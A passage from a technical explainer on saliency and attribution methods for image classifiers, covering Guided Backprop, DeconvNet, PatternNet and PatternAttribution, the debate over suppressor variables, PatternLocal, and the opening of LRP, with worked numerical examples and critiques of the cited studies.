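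For example, suppose an image patch has two pixels with the values (3, 0), and eight neurons take it as input. The neurons use four filters, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Two neurons share each filter, one with a weight of +1 to the class score and the other with a weight of −1.

- The gradient uses the neurons that are on, which are those with the filters (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each occurs once with each sign, so everything cancels and the gradient is (0, 0).
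- DeconvNet uses the neurons with a positive weight to the class score, whether they are on or off. The sum of all four filters is also (0, 0).
- Guided Backprop uses only neurons that are on and have a positive weight. It returns (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which points in the same direction as the patch.

If another class has the opposite weights, with every +1 and −1 swapped, Guided Backprop uses the other copy of each filter and again returns (2, 0).

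With only four filter directions, the match is rough. The patch (3, 1) would also give (2, 0). With many random filters the directions fill in, and the average becomes exact. A neuron is on only if its filter has a positive dot product with the patch, so every filter that Guided Backprop adds up points at least slightly toward the patch. In the directions at right angles to the patch, the filters point one way as often as the other, so these parts cancel. If the patch is p and the weights have standard deviation c, the average filter, counting each neuron that is off as zero, is

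(c/√(2π)) · p/‖p‖,

where ‖p‖ is the length of p, the square root of its summed squares.

The same reasoning explains the other two methods. Each map is a sum of filters, weighted by the backward values that reach them. In a random network these two factors are independent, so their averages multiply:

| Method | Average backward value | Average filter | Result for a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Zero | Along the patch | Noise |
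| DeconvNet | Positive | Zero | Noise |
| Guided Backprop | Positive | Along the patch | The patch |

Guided Backprop needs both ReLUs. The forward one selects filters that resemble the patch, and the backward one stops them from canceling.

The full map is the sum of the recovered patches, each at its place in the image. The formula divides each patch by its length, so a faint patch comes back as strongly as a bright one. Nie and colleagues assume that all patches have about the same length, but in real photographs they don't. The theorem is therefore better understood to mean that the map recovers the image with its local contrast evened out. Evening out the contrast doesn't make the picture more informative about the class.

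In the two-pixel example, the signal is (1, 0), but a wide random network would return the direction of the whole image, (3, 2), and a linear model returns the filter, (1, −1).

### Small filters and max-pooling

The number of neurons needed for a good average grows with the number of inputs each neuron receives. Nie et al. estimated that about a thousand filters are enough to bring the error below 0.1 when each filter covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colors and so has 27 weights. A neuron connected to every value of a 224 × 224 color image has 150,528 weights, so recovering the image would take far more neurons.

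Their experiments support this. Guided Backprop produced a recognizable picture of a tabby cat in a random convolutional network with 256 filters, but noise in a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden neurons. Even after they reduced the image to 64 × 64 pixels and increased the hidden layer to 70,000 neurons, the fully connected network produced a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters. The sharp pictures therefore depend partly on each neuron receiving input from only a small patch of the image.

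DeconvNet produced noise in the random convolutional network, as the theory predicts, but it produced a recognizable cat once Nie et al. added a max-pooling layer. DeconvNet ignores whether a neuron was on, but the pooling switches restore much of that information. Within each pooling block, the switch sends the backward value to the position where the filter responded most strongly, and the neuron there was usually on, so DeconvNet places the filter on a patch that it resembles. Springenberg et al.'s network had no pooling and therefore no switches, which is why DeconvNet failed there.

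The substitution isn't perfect. A switch can select a position where the neuron was off, if all the neurons in the block were off, and it skips other positions where neurons were on. Nie et al. suggest that these mismatches cause the strange textures in DeconvNet pictures. Guided Backprop's pictures get closer to the image as the number of filters grows, but DeconvNet's don't.

### Testing the theory on VGG-16

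A single random layer is very different from a real classifier, so Nie et al. ran several tests on VGG-16, which has 16 layers of weights and uses max-pooling.

Nie et al. first compared a network with random weights to the trained network. In the random network, the gradient map was noise, while Guided Backprop and DeconvNet reproduced the fine details of the input, a photograph of a cat. In the trained network, both methods still gave clear pictures of the cat, but some of the background disappeared. When Nie et al. switched from the highest-scoring class to randomly chosen classes, the gradient map changed a lot, while the other two maps hardly changed.

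They measured this on 10,000 ImageNet images. For each image, they chose two classes at random, computed a map for each class, and took the Euclidean distance between the two maps. On average, the distance was much larger for the gradient than for Guided Backprop or DeconvNet, in both the random and the trained network, so the cat was not an unusual case.

Another test used an adversarial example. The trained VGG-16 recognized a photograph of a panda but classified a slightly altered copy as a busby, a tall fur hat. Guided Backprop and DeconvNet gave almost the same picture for both images, while the gradient map changed considerably. We would expect the two methods' pictures to stay almost the same if they copy the image, since the image barely changed. The test is weaker evidence in favor of the gradient, because Smilkov and his co-authors found that gradient values also fluctuate under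 invisible changes that don't affect the classification.

Nie et al. concluded that the gradient is class-sensitive and that DeconvNet and Guided Backprop do "nothing but" partial image recovery. The experiments support the claim about image recovery better than the claim about the gradient.

### How much does the choice of class matter?

Two years earlier, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, questioned whether the pictures describe the selected neuron. They pointed out that a backward pass depends on both the selected neuron and the forward pass's record of the image, which consists of the pooling switches and the on/off states of the ReLUs. They kept this record fixed and changed the starting point from the most active neuron to a random one, and then to a random positive mixture of all the neurons in the layer. The pictures barely changed, especially when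 the backward pass started from a deep layer.

This weakens Zeiler and Fergus's interpretation of their pictures. They chose images that strongly activate a neuron, so the images were already typical of that neuron before they applied DeconvNet. If nine photographs of dogs activate a neuron, nine sharp copies of parts of those photographs will also show dogs. The gray-square test doesn't settle whether their interpretation is right, because a neuron in the middle of a network responds only to a limited region of the image. Covering that region should reduce the neuron's activity even if DeconvNet's picture shows the wrong pattern within it.

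The record from the forward pass contains a surprising amount of information about the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi trained separate networks to reconstruct images from a classifier's output and parts of this record. Adding the switches gave a reconstruction error 36% lower than adding the ReLU states, and adding both lowered it by another 15%. They compared the record to the phase of a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a phase, which is the position of its peaks, and an amplitude, which is its strength. If we keep the phases and replace the amplitudes with random numbers, we can still recognize the edges in the image. Switches and ReLU states similarly preserve where features occur but not how strong they are.

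Mahendran and Vedaldi found the same weak dependence on the selected neuron for the plain gradient, which seems to contradict Nie et al.'s findings. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab measured this dependence in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (2020). Again using VGG-16, they computed maps for the highest- and lowest-scoring class of each image and compared the edge patterns in the two maps. The average correlation was 0.99 for Guided Backprop and 0.44 for the gradient, where 1 would mean that the choice of class makes no difference.

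They also tested images that contain several kinds of object, checking whether the brightest pixel of each kind's map fell on the right object. It did 48.7% of the time for Guided Backprop and 52.7% for the gradient. Then they used only the map for the top-scoring class to locate every object in the image. This should hurt a class-sensitive method, but Guided Backprop's success rate fell only to 47.5%. The gradient's fell further, to 45.1%, but not dramatically.

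The gradient is therefore only partly class-sensitive. Its individual pixel values change a lot from class to class, which produces large distances in Nie et al.'s test, but the bright region often stays on the same object. That is probably why Mahendran and Vedaldi, who judged the pictures by eye, saw so little difference.

Khakzar et al. also tested whether blocking negative values causes the problem. RectGrad, Kim et al.'s remedy for noisy gradients, passes a backward value only if its product with the neuron's activation exceeds a threshold, so negative values never pass. Its correlation between classes was 0.99, like Guided Backprop's. When Khakzar et al. changed the rule to let large negative values through as well, the correlation fell to 0.72. The rest of the method stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the positive-only rule causes much of the problem.

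### Sharper pictures do not find objects better

A map that ignores the class could still help find whatever object is in the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this on 4,276 ImageNet images in which people had marked the main object. They used each map as the starting point for a standard segmentation program and compared the program's region with the marked one. The score is the area shared by the two regions divided by the area they cover together, so 100% is a perfect match. As a baseline, they gave the program the same blurry blob for every image.

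| Starting point | Score with AlexNet | Score with VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 57.1% | 56.3% |
| Guided Backprop (their version, called DeSaliNet) | 55.6% | 56.3% |
| DeconvNet | 48.3% | 48.2% |
| Fixed blob | 46.3% | 46.3% |

DeconvNet was only about two points better than the blob, which contains no information about the image. DeconvNet's picture from the last layer covers the whole photograph fairly evenly. Guided Backprop did find the object, but its sharper pictures did no better than the much noisier gradient in this task, the only one that measured how useful the pictures were. The test may understate how much information Guided Backprop's pictures contain, because the segmentation program seemed to work better with diffuse maps. A map that shows only outlines can leave holes in the object.

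### What training changes

Guided Backprop gives different pictures for random and trained networks, so it does more than copy the image. The pictures differ because a trained network's filters no longer point in all directions. The first layer mostly learns to detect edges, so a smooth patch of sky activates few neurons and leaves little trace in the map. Later layers remove more patches.

Nie et al. located this effect by loading the trained weights of VGG-16 only up to a certain layer and leaving the rest random. As they loaded more convolutional layers, more of the background disappeared from the Guided Backprop picture. Once they had loaded the first convolutional layer of the fifth and last block, loading further layers hardly changed the picture, even when these included the fully connected layers that turn features into class scores. A network with trained convolutional layers but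 random fully connected layers therefore produces almost the same map as a working classifier, even though it can't classify anything.

They also did the reverse, keeping all the trained weights except those of one layer:

- With random weights in the first convolutional layer, the picture became blurry.
- With random weights in a layer of the third block, it was sharp but contained much of the background.
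- With random weights in a layer of the fifth block, it was sharp and had little background.

The early layers thus matter most for the picture, even though the later layers contain the features that distinguish one class from another.

To explain why this filtering ignores the class, Nie et al. plotted the incoming weights of two neurons in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 and found nearly identical distributions. They inferred that every neuron in the layer sends back almost the same picture, and that any positive mixture of neurons therefore does too. This doesn't follow, because weights with the same distribution can have opposite effects, as (1, −1) and (−1, 1) do. The measurements on 10,000 images are much better evidence for the conclusion.

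The filtering is still more than edge detection. Nie et al. compared Guided Backprop with a simple edge detector that subtracts each pixel's left neighbor from it. The pictures looked similar at first glance, but Guided Backprop also removed some background patches that the detector kept. A Guided Backprop map of a trained network therefore shows roughly which edges and textures get through its convolutional layers.

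### A wider class of rules

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, extended the image-recovery result to other methods. They define a negative filtering rule as a backward pass that increases the gradient's dot product with the layer's input by discarding some of the gradient's terms. We can check that Guided Backprop does this using the table of four neurons. If we ignore the biases, we get the dot product by multiplying each neuron's forward sum by the value passed back and adding the results. The gradient gives 2·(−1) + 3·2 = 4. Guided Backprop drops the negative term and gives 6.

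By this measure, each layer pulls the backward values closer to that layer's input. Zheng and his co-authors show that the definition also covers RectGrad and the positive-only rules of layer-wise relevance propagation and Deep Taylor decomposition, which are attribution methods. The definition doesn't cover DeconvNet, which gives (−1)·4 + 3·2 = 2 in the example. This is consistent with DeconvNet's reliance on max-pooling.

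Their version of the theorem also holds for non-Gaussian random weights, as long as the filters point in every direction equally often. To test this, they filled VGG-16 with three kinds of random weights and measured how closely the maps matched the image. Non-Gaussian weights that met this condition did about as well as Gaussian ones. Weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, which favor some directions over others, did clearly worse and distorted the colors.

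Zheng and colleagues pointed out that the earlier theory's proof for one layer does not carry over directly to deep networks, because it treats the backward values as independent of the filters. That independence is lost once a higher layer has pulled the backward values toward its input. They proved that, under certain conditions, this dependence helps, in that backward values that match a hidden layer's activations bring the map at least as close to the image as random ones do. The theorem requires the filters to be equal in length and at right angles to each other, which is nearly true of random weights but less so of trained ones. In VGG-16, the match with the image improved as they applied the modified rules to more layers, and it was much better with random weights than with trained ones.

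The theory also predicts that replacing trained weights in the upper layers with random ones will make little difference to a map, because random weights still pull the backward values toward the input. Removing most of the weights, however, should break this process. When Zheng et al. kept only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer, and only the first row and column of each convolutional filter, the maps lost much of their content. These methods are therefore insensitive to what the upper layers have learned, but still need enough connections in those layers to carry the image back.

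### Is the picture the information that the network used?

Nie et al. considered Guided Backprop unrelated, in principle, to the network's decisions. Zheng et al. disagree, arguing that critics have misread the maps as importance scores for individual pixels. In their view, the map is a picture of the input information the network uses to make its decision. A dark or negative value would then be part of the picture, like a dark area in a photograph, rather than evidence against the class.

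Zheng et al. have some evidence that trained networks filter image information in a meaningful way. In maps of a bird on a branch, the trained VGG-16 kept the bird's edges and lost the branches. When they started the backward pass from the activations of a middle layer instead, the branches reappeared, but the colors were still missing. They concluded that lower layers discard color and higher layers discard background.

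They also rescaled each Guided Backprop map to the range of ordinary pixel values, fed it back into a network as if it were a photograph, and looked at how much each feature in the last layer contributed to the class score. Their measure is 1 if these contributions are the same for the map as for the original image, and it falls as the contributions change. For example, if two features contribute 3 and 1 for the image but 2 and 1 for the map, the total change is 1 out of the image's total of 4, so the measure is 0.75.

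For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 (92.47% accuracy), the map preserved much of the original response for one group of images but not for the other. The network was more likely to be right about images in the first group. Deleting the pixels with low values in the map, as many tests of saliency maps do, gave a much weaker relationship with accuracy. The relationship became stronger when Zheng et al. deleted pixels by absolute value, which kept those with large negative values. This supports their claim that the negative values are part of the picture.

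They also trained networks with backdoors, hidden triggers that make a network choose a particular class. Of the four kinds of trigger, two worked much the same when the network saw only the map, and the other two depended on the rest of the image. The maps included the trigger in all four cases. That could help someone looking for a suspicious pattern, but a map that keeps most of the edges will also include many patterns that don't affect the decision.

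A more basic problem with using the feedback measure as evidence for Zheng et al.'s interpretation is that a method can score well by copying the image. The original photograph would score a perfect 1 if we fed it back into the network, because nothing would have changed. It contains all the information the network used, but it doesn't show which information that was. A fairer test would compare the Guided Backprop map with pictures that look similar but don't depend on the network, such as the output of an edge detector.

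Their criticism of reading the maps as scores is convincing. But "used in the decision" is too strong, because the picture stays nearly the same when the class changes, or when random weights replace the layers that make the decision. "Information that gets through the convolutional layers" fits the evidence better. In the bird photograph, the missing branches suggest that the network has filtered out part of the background. The bird's visible outline doesn't show whether the network relied on the beak, the wings or the overall shape, or whether the same outline would have supported a different class.

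Guided Backprop is still used. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) applies it to recordings of the heart's electrical activity, for the usual reason that blocking negative gradients brings out features with a positive influence. The image-recovery results are a reason for caution, because a map highlighting the sharp peaks of each beat could look medically sensible even if the classifier relied on something else.

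## Estimating the signal from data: PatternNet and PatternAttribution

DeconvNet and Guided Backprop build their images from filters, but showing the signal requires the pattern, which depends on the data as well as the weights. Haufe and colleagues showed how to compute the pattern for a linear model, and Kindermans and colleagues extended the method to every neuron of a deep network.

### From filter to pattern

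We can measure the pattern by running the model on many images and comparing each pixel with the output:

a = cov[x, y] / var(y).

Here y is the model's output, and cov[x, y] lists the covariance of each pixel with that output. Four images from the two-pixel example are enough to try this:

| y | ε | Image | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (3, 2) | 1 |
| 1 | −2 | (−1, −2) | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | (1, 2) | −1 |
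| −1 | −2 | (−3, −2) | −1 |

The pixels and the output all average zero, so each covariance is the average of the pixel's value times the output. For the left pixel this is (3 − 1 − 1 + 3)/4 = 1, and for the right pixel it is (2 − 2 − 2 + 2)/4 = 0. The variance of the output is 1, so the pattern is (1, 0), which is correct. The filter-based estimate, which assumes that the signal lies along the filter, is w/(w·w) = (0.5, −0.5).

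The same pattern comes from the formula a = Σw/var(y), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the pixels. In the four images, the left pixel has variance 5, the right pixel has variance 4, and their covariance is 4, so Σw = (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0). The missing information was therefore Σ, a property of the data. Haufe and colleagues proved that the formula gives the only pattern that leaves a remainder uncorrelated with the output. In their example of a classifier that gives an uninformative channel twice the weight of an informative one, the formula turns the filter (1, 2) into a multiple of (1, 0).

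The calculation uses the model's output rather than the correct labels, so the pattern shows what varies with that output, even if the model has learned to extract the wrong thing.

### Scoring an estimate when nobody knows the signal

Inside a deep network, nobody knows the true signal of a neuron. Kindermans and colleagues therefore devised a score, ρ, that measures how much information about the output an estimate leaves behind:

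1. Subtract the estimated signal from the neuron's input. The remainder is the estimated distractor.
2. Find the weighted sum of the remainder that correlates best with the neuron's output.
3. Subtract that correlation from 1.

As a formula,

ρ(S) = 1 − max corr(w·x, v·(x − S(x))),

where S(x) is the estimated signal and the maximum is over all weight vectors v. A true distractor contains no information about the output, so a perfect estimate scores 1.

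For the four images, the filter-based estimate leaves the remainders (2.5, 2.5), (−1.5, −1.5), (1.5, 1.5) and (−2.5, −2.5). Their correlation with the output is 0.24, so ρ is 0.76. The pattern (1, 0) leaves remainders that are multiples of (1, 1) and uncorrelated with the output, so its ρ is 1.

The score ρ penalizes lost signal but not included distractor. An estimator that returns the whole input as the signal keeps the entire distractor, but it is not penalized because it leaves a remainder of zero, from which nothing can be predicted. This is harmless when we compare estimators that multiply a fixed direction by the output, because they cannot let the distractor in.

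### Why a ReLU needs two patterns

A ReLU outputs zero for every negative sum, so training only has to make the filter cancel the distractor accurately when the sum is positive. The images that activate a neuron may differ from the others in both signal and distractor, and a single pattern would average over the two groups.

Suppose a neuron with the filter (1, −1) receives the images (3, 2), (−1, −2), (2, 3) and (−2, −1). The first two contain an extra 1 in the left pixel and give a weighted sum of 1. The last two contain an extra 1 in the right pixel and give a weighted sum of −1. A single pattern computed from all four images is (0.5, −0.5), which describes neither group and again equals the filter-based estimate.

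The two-component estimator computes one pattern for each group. For positive sums, the pattern is

a₊ = m/(w·m), with m = E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y].

E₊ is the average over images with a positive sum, and E is the average over all images. In the example, the mean output E[y] is zero, so m is the average of (3, 2) and (−1, −2), which is (1, 0). The same calculation for negative sums gives a₋ = (0, −1). Multiplying a₋ by an output of −1 gives (0, 1), the extra brightness in the right pixel.

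Kindermans and colleagues compared four estimators. The table shows their results for the image (3, 2) in the original two-pixel example, where both groups have the same pattern. The attribution is the signal multiplied by the filter.

| Estimator | Estimated signal | Signal for (3, 2) | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | x | (3, 2) | (3, −2) |
| Filter-based | w(w·x)/(w·w) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
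| Linear | a(w·x) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Two-component | a₊(w·x) or a₋(w·x), depending on the sign of w·x | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

### Two new backward passes

PatternNet runs the same backward pass as the gradient, including the zeros at neurons that were off, but replaces each neuron's weights with its pattern a₊.

For the small network max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₂ − x₁) and the image (3, 2), Guided Backprop returned the filter (1, −1), whereas PatternNet returns the true signal, (1, 0). Whenever the output is positive, only the first hidden neuron is on, so the output neuron's pattern is (1, 0). PatternNet therefore passes the whole output of 1 back to the first hidden neuron, whose own pattern over the pixels is also (1, 0).

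PatternAttribution replaces each weight with the weight times the matching entry of the pattern a₊. For the filter (1, −1) and the pattern (1, 0), the resulting multipliers are 1·1 = 1 and −1·0 = 0, so the left pixel receives all of the attribution. A neuron's multipliers sum to 1 because a₊ is scaled so that w·a₊ = 1.

Both methods have to learn the patterns once for each network. For VGG-16, this took three to four hours on four GPUs. After that, computing a map takes about as much computation as a gradient.

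### The tests on VGG-16

Kindermans and colleagues split ImageNet so that no estimator could score well by memorizing images. They learned the patterns on the first half of the training set and fitted the vector v for ρ on the second half. All the results come from the 50,000 validation images.

Random directions removed almost no information about the output. The filter-based estimator removed some in the first layer, where filters resemble the edges they detect, but in higher layers it was not much better than random. The two learned estimators did far better in every layer. They were about equal in all but one convolutional layer, and the two-component estimator was best in the fully connected layers.

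As expected, the learned patterns scored highest, since their formulas come from maximizing ρ. The filters' low scores are more informative, because they are evidence that VGG-16 has structured distractors to cancel.

A second experiment tested whole maps. It divided each image into patches of 9 × 9 pixels and ranked the patches by their total attribution. It then replaced up to 100 patches (about 16% of the image), highest-ranked first, with each patch's mean color, and tracked the probability of the class that the network had originally chosen. The faster the probability falls, the better the map has found regions that the network needs.

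The two-component estimator (PatternAttribution) performed best by a large margin. The identity estimator came second, slightly ahead of the filter-based one. The linear estimator beat only the random ordering.

A high ρ for individual neurons evidently doesn't guarantee a good map of the whole network. The linear estimator had scored much higher than the filter-based one neuron by neuron, yet it produced a worse map. Its low ρ in the fully connected layers may be part of the reason, since the backward pass starts there and carries any error down to the pixels, but the filters scored even lower in those layers. Maps built from patterns also lose information from the later layers.

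Kindermans and colleagues took PatternNet's crisp pictures, which look close to the original photograph, as further support for the method. This is weak evidence, because Guided Backprop also produces crisp pictures but does not reliably explain the model's output.

### Is a highlighted suppressor a mistake?

In the two-pixel example, PatternAttribution assigns 0 to the right-hand pixel, while the gradient assigns it −1. That pixel is a suppressor variable, useful only for canceling noise, and researchers disagree about whether a saliency map should highlight it.

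*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) proposed a data-based definition under which a feature can be important only if it statistically depends on the target, so any highlighted suppressor is a false positive. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues applied this definition to a problem much like the two-pixel example and derived formulas for what many popular methods return. The gradient, integrated gradients and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's behavior around one input, gave the suppressor a nonzero value, while the pattern and PatternAttribution gave it zero. The methods that gave zero used the statistics of the training data, whereas most of the others used only the model.

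Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that the definition matters because of how people use the maps. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will use age to correct the blood pressure reading. A doctor who sees age highlighted may conclude that age is a risk factor, or reject a sound model because it seems to rely on something irrelevant. Similarly, a hiring model may put weight on a protected attribute to remove that attribute's influence from another input.

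Kindermans and colleagues showed that for a linear model, LRP gives weight times input, which is (3, −2) for the image (3, 2), while the weight vector is (1, −1) for every image. Wilming and colleagues mistakenly cite them for the claim that the scores from LRP and Deep Taylor decomposition both reduce to the weight vector. Deep Taylor decomposition can give different answers depending on the reference point chosen for each neuron, and PatternAttribution is itself a version of it with a learned reference point. Wilming and colleagues' formula for integrated gradients is also wrong, because by their own definition the method gives each feature of a linear model its weight times its difference from the baseline. The suppressor still usually gets a nonzero value under all these methods, so their main conclusion holds, but under LRP that value changes with the image and is zero when the right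 pixel is zero.

On the opposing view, a map should show what the model does. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, discuss Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all possible orders of revealing the features to the model. At each step, we have to fill in the features that are still hidden. The interventional version fills them in without regard to the revealed features, while the observational version uses values that are likely given the revealed features.

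They tested the interventional and observational versions on a model that predicts loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their average values. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much more, because it credits only inputs that affect the model's output. An applicant who wants this bank to change its decision needs that ranking. In a mortality model that did not use body mass index as an input, the observational version still credited body mass index because it correlates with waist size and other inputs.

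The order reversed for a scientific question. In a simulation where drug response depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the observational ranking recovered more of the 40. A biologist uses the model only as a tool for learning about the genes.

Being true to the data in this sense still doesn't remove suppressors. If y and ε are Gaussian with variances 1 and 4, the observational Shapley values for the image (3, 2) are 0.8 and 0.2. The right pixel gets credit because it determines y once we know the left pixel. *cc-Shapley* (2026) describes suppression as an association that appears only when we condition on a variable with two causes, here the left pixel.

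Both sides are right about the two-pixel model. If the disturbance in the scene grows from 2 to 3, both pixels change and the image becomes (4, 3), but the output is still 1, so the model is unaffected by the disturbance in this sense. It still depends on the disturbance in the sense that editing only the right pixel changes the output.

"False positive" is therefore the right term only if a map is meant to show where the evidence is, rather than to describe the model's computation. Reading either kind of map as the other is misleading. For example, a developer who removed the right-hand pixel because its pattern is zero would be left with y + ε, which has a correlation of only 0.45 with y in the four images. Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, and that developers need this information to remove unused inputs. Their stronger point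 is that users routinely draw conclusions about the data from maps that describe only the model.

The patch test on VGG-16 measures how much the model's predictions depend on particular image regions. Wilming and colleagues showed that tests of this kind also rate suppressors as important, because removing one makes predictions worse. PatternAttribution did best on this test, so it found regions the network depends on. That is useful, but it doesn't confirm that those regions contain the signal.

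### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Both sides assume that the maps mainly depend on the model or on the statistics it has learned. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption by training networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In one version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was informative. In another, it appeared on half of each, so it was uninformative but could act as a suppressor. The third had no watermarks.

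The networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. Their area under the ROC curve, a measure of accuracy for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the class. But five methods, including DeconvNet, integrated gradients and two versions of LRP, gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance in all three groups of networks. Whether a test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this relative importance, compared with only 2% to 3% for whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative during training.

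Clark and colleagues then reversed the number coding so that dark pixels had high values, without changing how the pictures looked. Some methods, including one version of LRP, now assigned less importance to the watermarked area than to the same area without the watermark. This makes sense for methods that multiply by the input, because a bright watermark now has small values.

They concluded that the maps are largely independent of the model, which goes somewhat too far. A network that has never seen a watermark may still respond to one, and a map that highlights it would then correctly reflect the network's computation. But the results show that a bright watermark on a map is very weak evidence that the network learned to use it as a clue. They also show that suppression isn't the main reason for the highlighting, since the maps highlighted watermarks most for the networks trained without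 them. None of the five methods used patterns.

### PatternLocal

PatternNet and PatternAttribution solve the suppressor problem in a linear model, but this guarantee doesn't extend to deep networks. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) introduced a benchmark of synthetic images in which the informative pixels are known. Both methods did well on its linear task but less well on most of the nonlinear ones. They did worse when the position of the informative shape varied between images, probably because averaging a pattern over many images blurs the shape.

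Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, responded with PatternLocal, which estimates a separate pattern around each image:

1. Describe the image by a smaller set of features if necessary, such as superpixels, which are small regions of similar pixels.
2. Fit a linear model that approximates the network near this image, for example with LIME.
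3. Apply that linear model to the training images, giving more weight to those that resemble the image under study.
4. Compute the covariance of each feature with the linear model's output, and divide by the output's variance plus a small constant that keeps the result stable.

The last step is the formula of Haufe and colleagues again, restricted to a neighborhood.

Their main example has three inputs, (s₁ + d, s₂ − d, d), and the class depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The third input is a suppressor, which the model can use to remove d from the other two. With s₁ = 1, s₂ = 2 and d = 1, the input is (2, 1, 1), and the gradient of the best decision function is proportional to (2, 1, −1). If s₁, s₂ and d each have variance 1, multiplying this gradient by the covariance matrix gives (2, 1, 0), so the suppressor's entry becomes zero.

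They present this as true for any neighborhood that treats all directions equally, but the calculation uses the covariances of the full data set, and weighting the data toward one point changes them. In a very small neighborhood, the weighted data spread about equally in every direction, so the pattern becomes the gradient again and includes the suppressor. Describing one image closely therefore conflicts with removing suppressors.

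The example also shows a problem with defining importance as an association between a single feature and the target. Neither of the first two inputs is associated with the class on its own, because s₁ is uninformative about the class unless we know the sign of s₂. Under this definition all three inputs should get zero, but PatternLocal sensibly gives the first two credit. *cc-Shapley* also argues that looking at features one at a time is not enough, and instead uses causal interventions to avoid the false association.

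On the XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods on most of the nonlinear tasks. The exception was a task with moving shapes and smooth, correlated noise, where simple edge detectors did as well or better. The comparison somewhat favors PatternLocal, because Gjølbye and colleagues tuned its settings on separate validation images, using known answers that aren't available for a real classifier. They also tuned the other methods where possible, but the gradient and Guided Backprop have no settings to tune.

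A second benchmark used brain scans with artificial lesions, and the results were mixed. The table gives two error measures, and lower is better for both. Distance measures how far the map's values must be moved to match the lesions, and misplaced share is the fraction of the map's total that lies outside them. Each is calculated for the whole map and for only the parts with an importance above 0.9.

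| Method | Distance, whole map | Distance, above 0.9 | Misplaced share, whole map | Misplaced share, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 0.969 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 0.971 | 0.976 |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 0.171 | 0.933 | 0.804 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 0.894 | 0.538 |
| Laplace edge detector | 0.131 | 0.185 | 0.956 | 1.000 |

For whole maps, PatternLocal was only slightly better than LIME and worse than the gradient, integrated gradients and even the edge detector. Above the threshold, PatternLocal had the smallest distance, but integrated gradients still had a much smaller misplaced share on average. This share varied widely between images. Gjølbye and colleagues argue that people look mainly at the brightest regions, and this is a fair reason to report the thresholded comparison. But these results don't support their summary that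 PatternLocal consistently outperformed existing methods on both benchmarks.

The method also needs training images that resemble the one under study and line up with it, so that the same position shows the same kind of thing in each image. Brain scans meet this condition reasonably well, but ordinary photographs, for which most saliency methods were designed, usually don't.

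## Attribution passed back layer by layer: LRP, Deep Taylor and DeepLIFT

PatternAttribution has to learn its patterns from training images before it can divide a class score among the pixels. Other attribution methods need only the trained network, the image and sometimes a reference image. They divide the output neuron's score among the neurons in the layer below, then divide each neuron's amount among its own inputs, and so on down to the pixels. The amount that a neuron or pixel receives is its relevance.

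Conservation means that each layer passes back the same total it received, so the relevances in every layer sum to the class score. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) lists layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), DeepLIFT and Excitation Backprop as methods designed to preserve a total in this way. Like completeness, conservation allows many ways to divide that total.

### Two maps with the same sum

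Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), output = 2h₁ + h₂.

For the input (2, 1), h₁ is 1, h₂ is 3 and the output is 5.

The simplest way to divide the 5 is gradient times input, which multiplies each input by the derivative of the score S:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ.

Both hidden neurons are on, so near this input the output equals 2(x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) = 3x₁ − x₂. The gradient is (3, −1) and the map is (6, −1).

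Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP. Its basic rule, LRP-z (also known as LRP-0), divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed to the neuron's sum. If zᵢⱼ is the value of input i times its weight to neuron j, the rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ.

The output neuron received 2 from h₁ and 3 from h₂, so these are their relevances. h₁ received 2 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, which sum to 1, so it passes back 2 · 2/1 = 4 to x₁ and 2 · (−1)/1 = −2 to x₂. Likewise, h₂ passes back 2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. The totals are (6, −1), the same as for gradient times input. Dividing by a sum close to zero is numerically unstable, so a common variant, ε-LRP, moves the denominator away from zero by a small constant ε.

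The αβ rule treats positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁻) Rⱼ, with α − β = 1.

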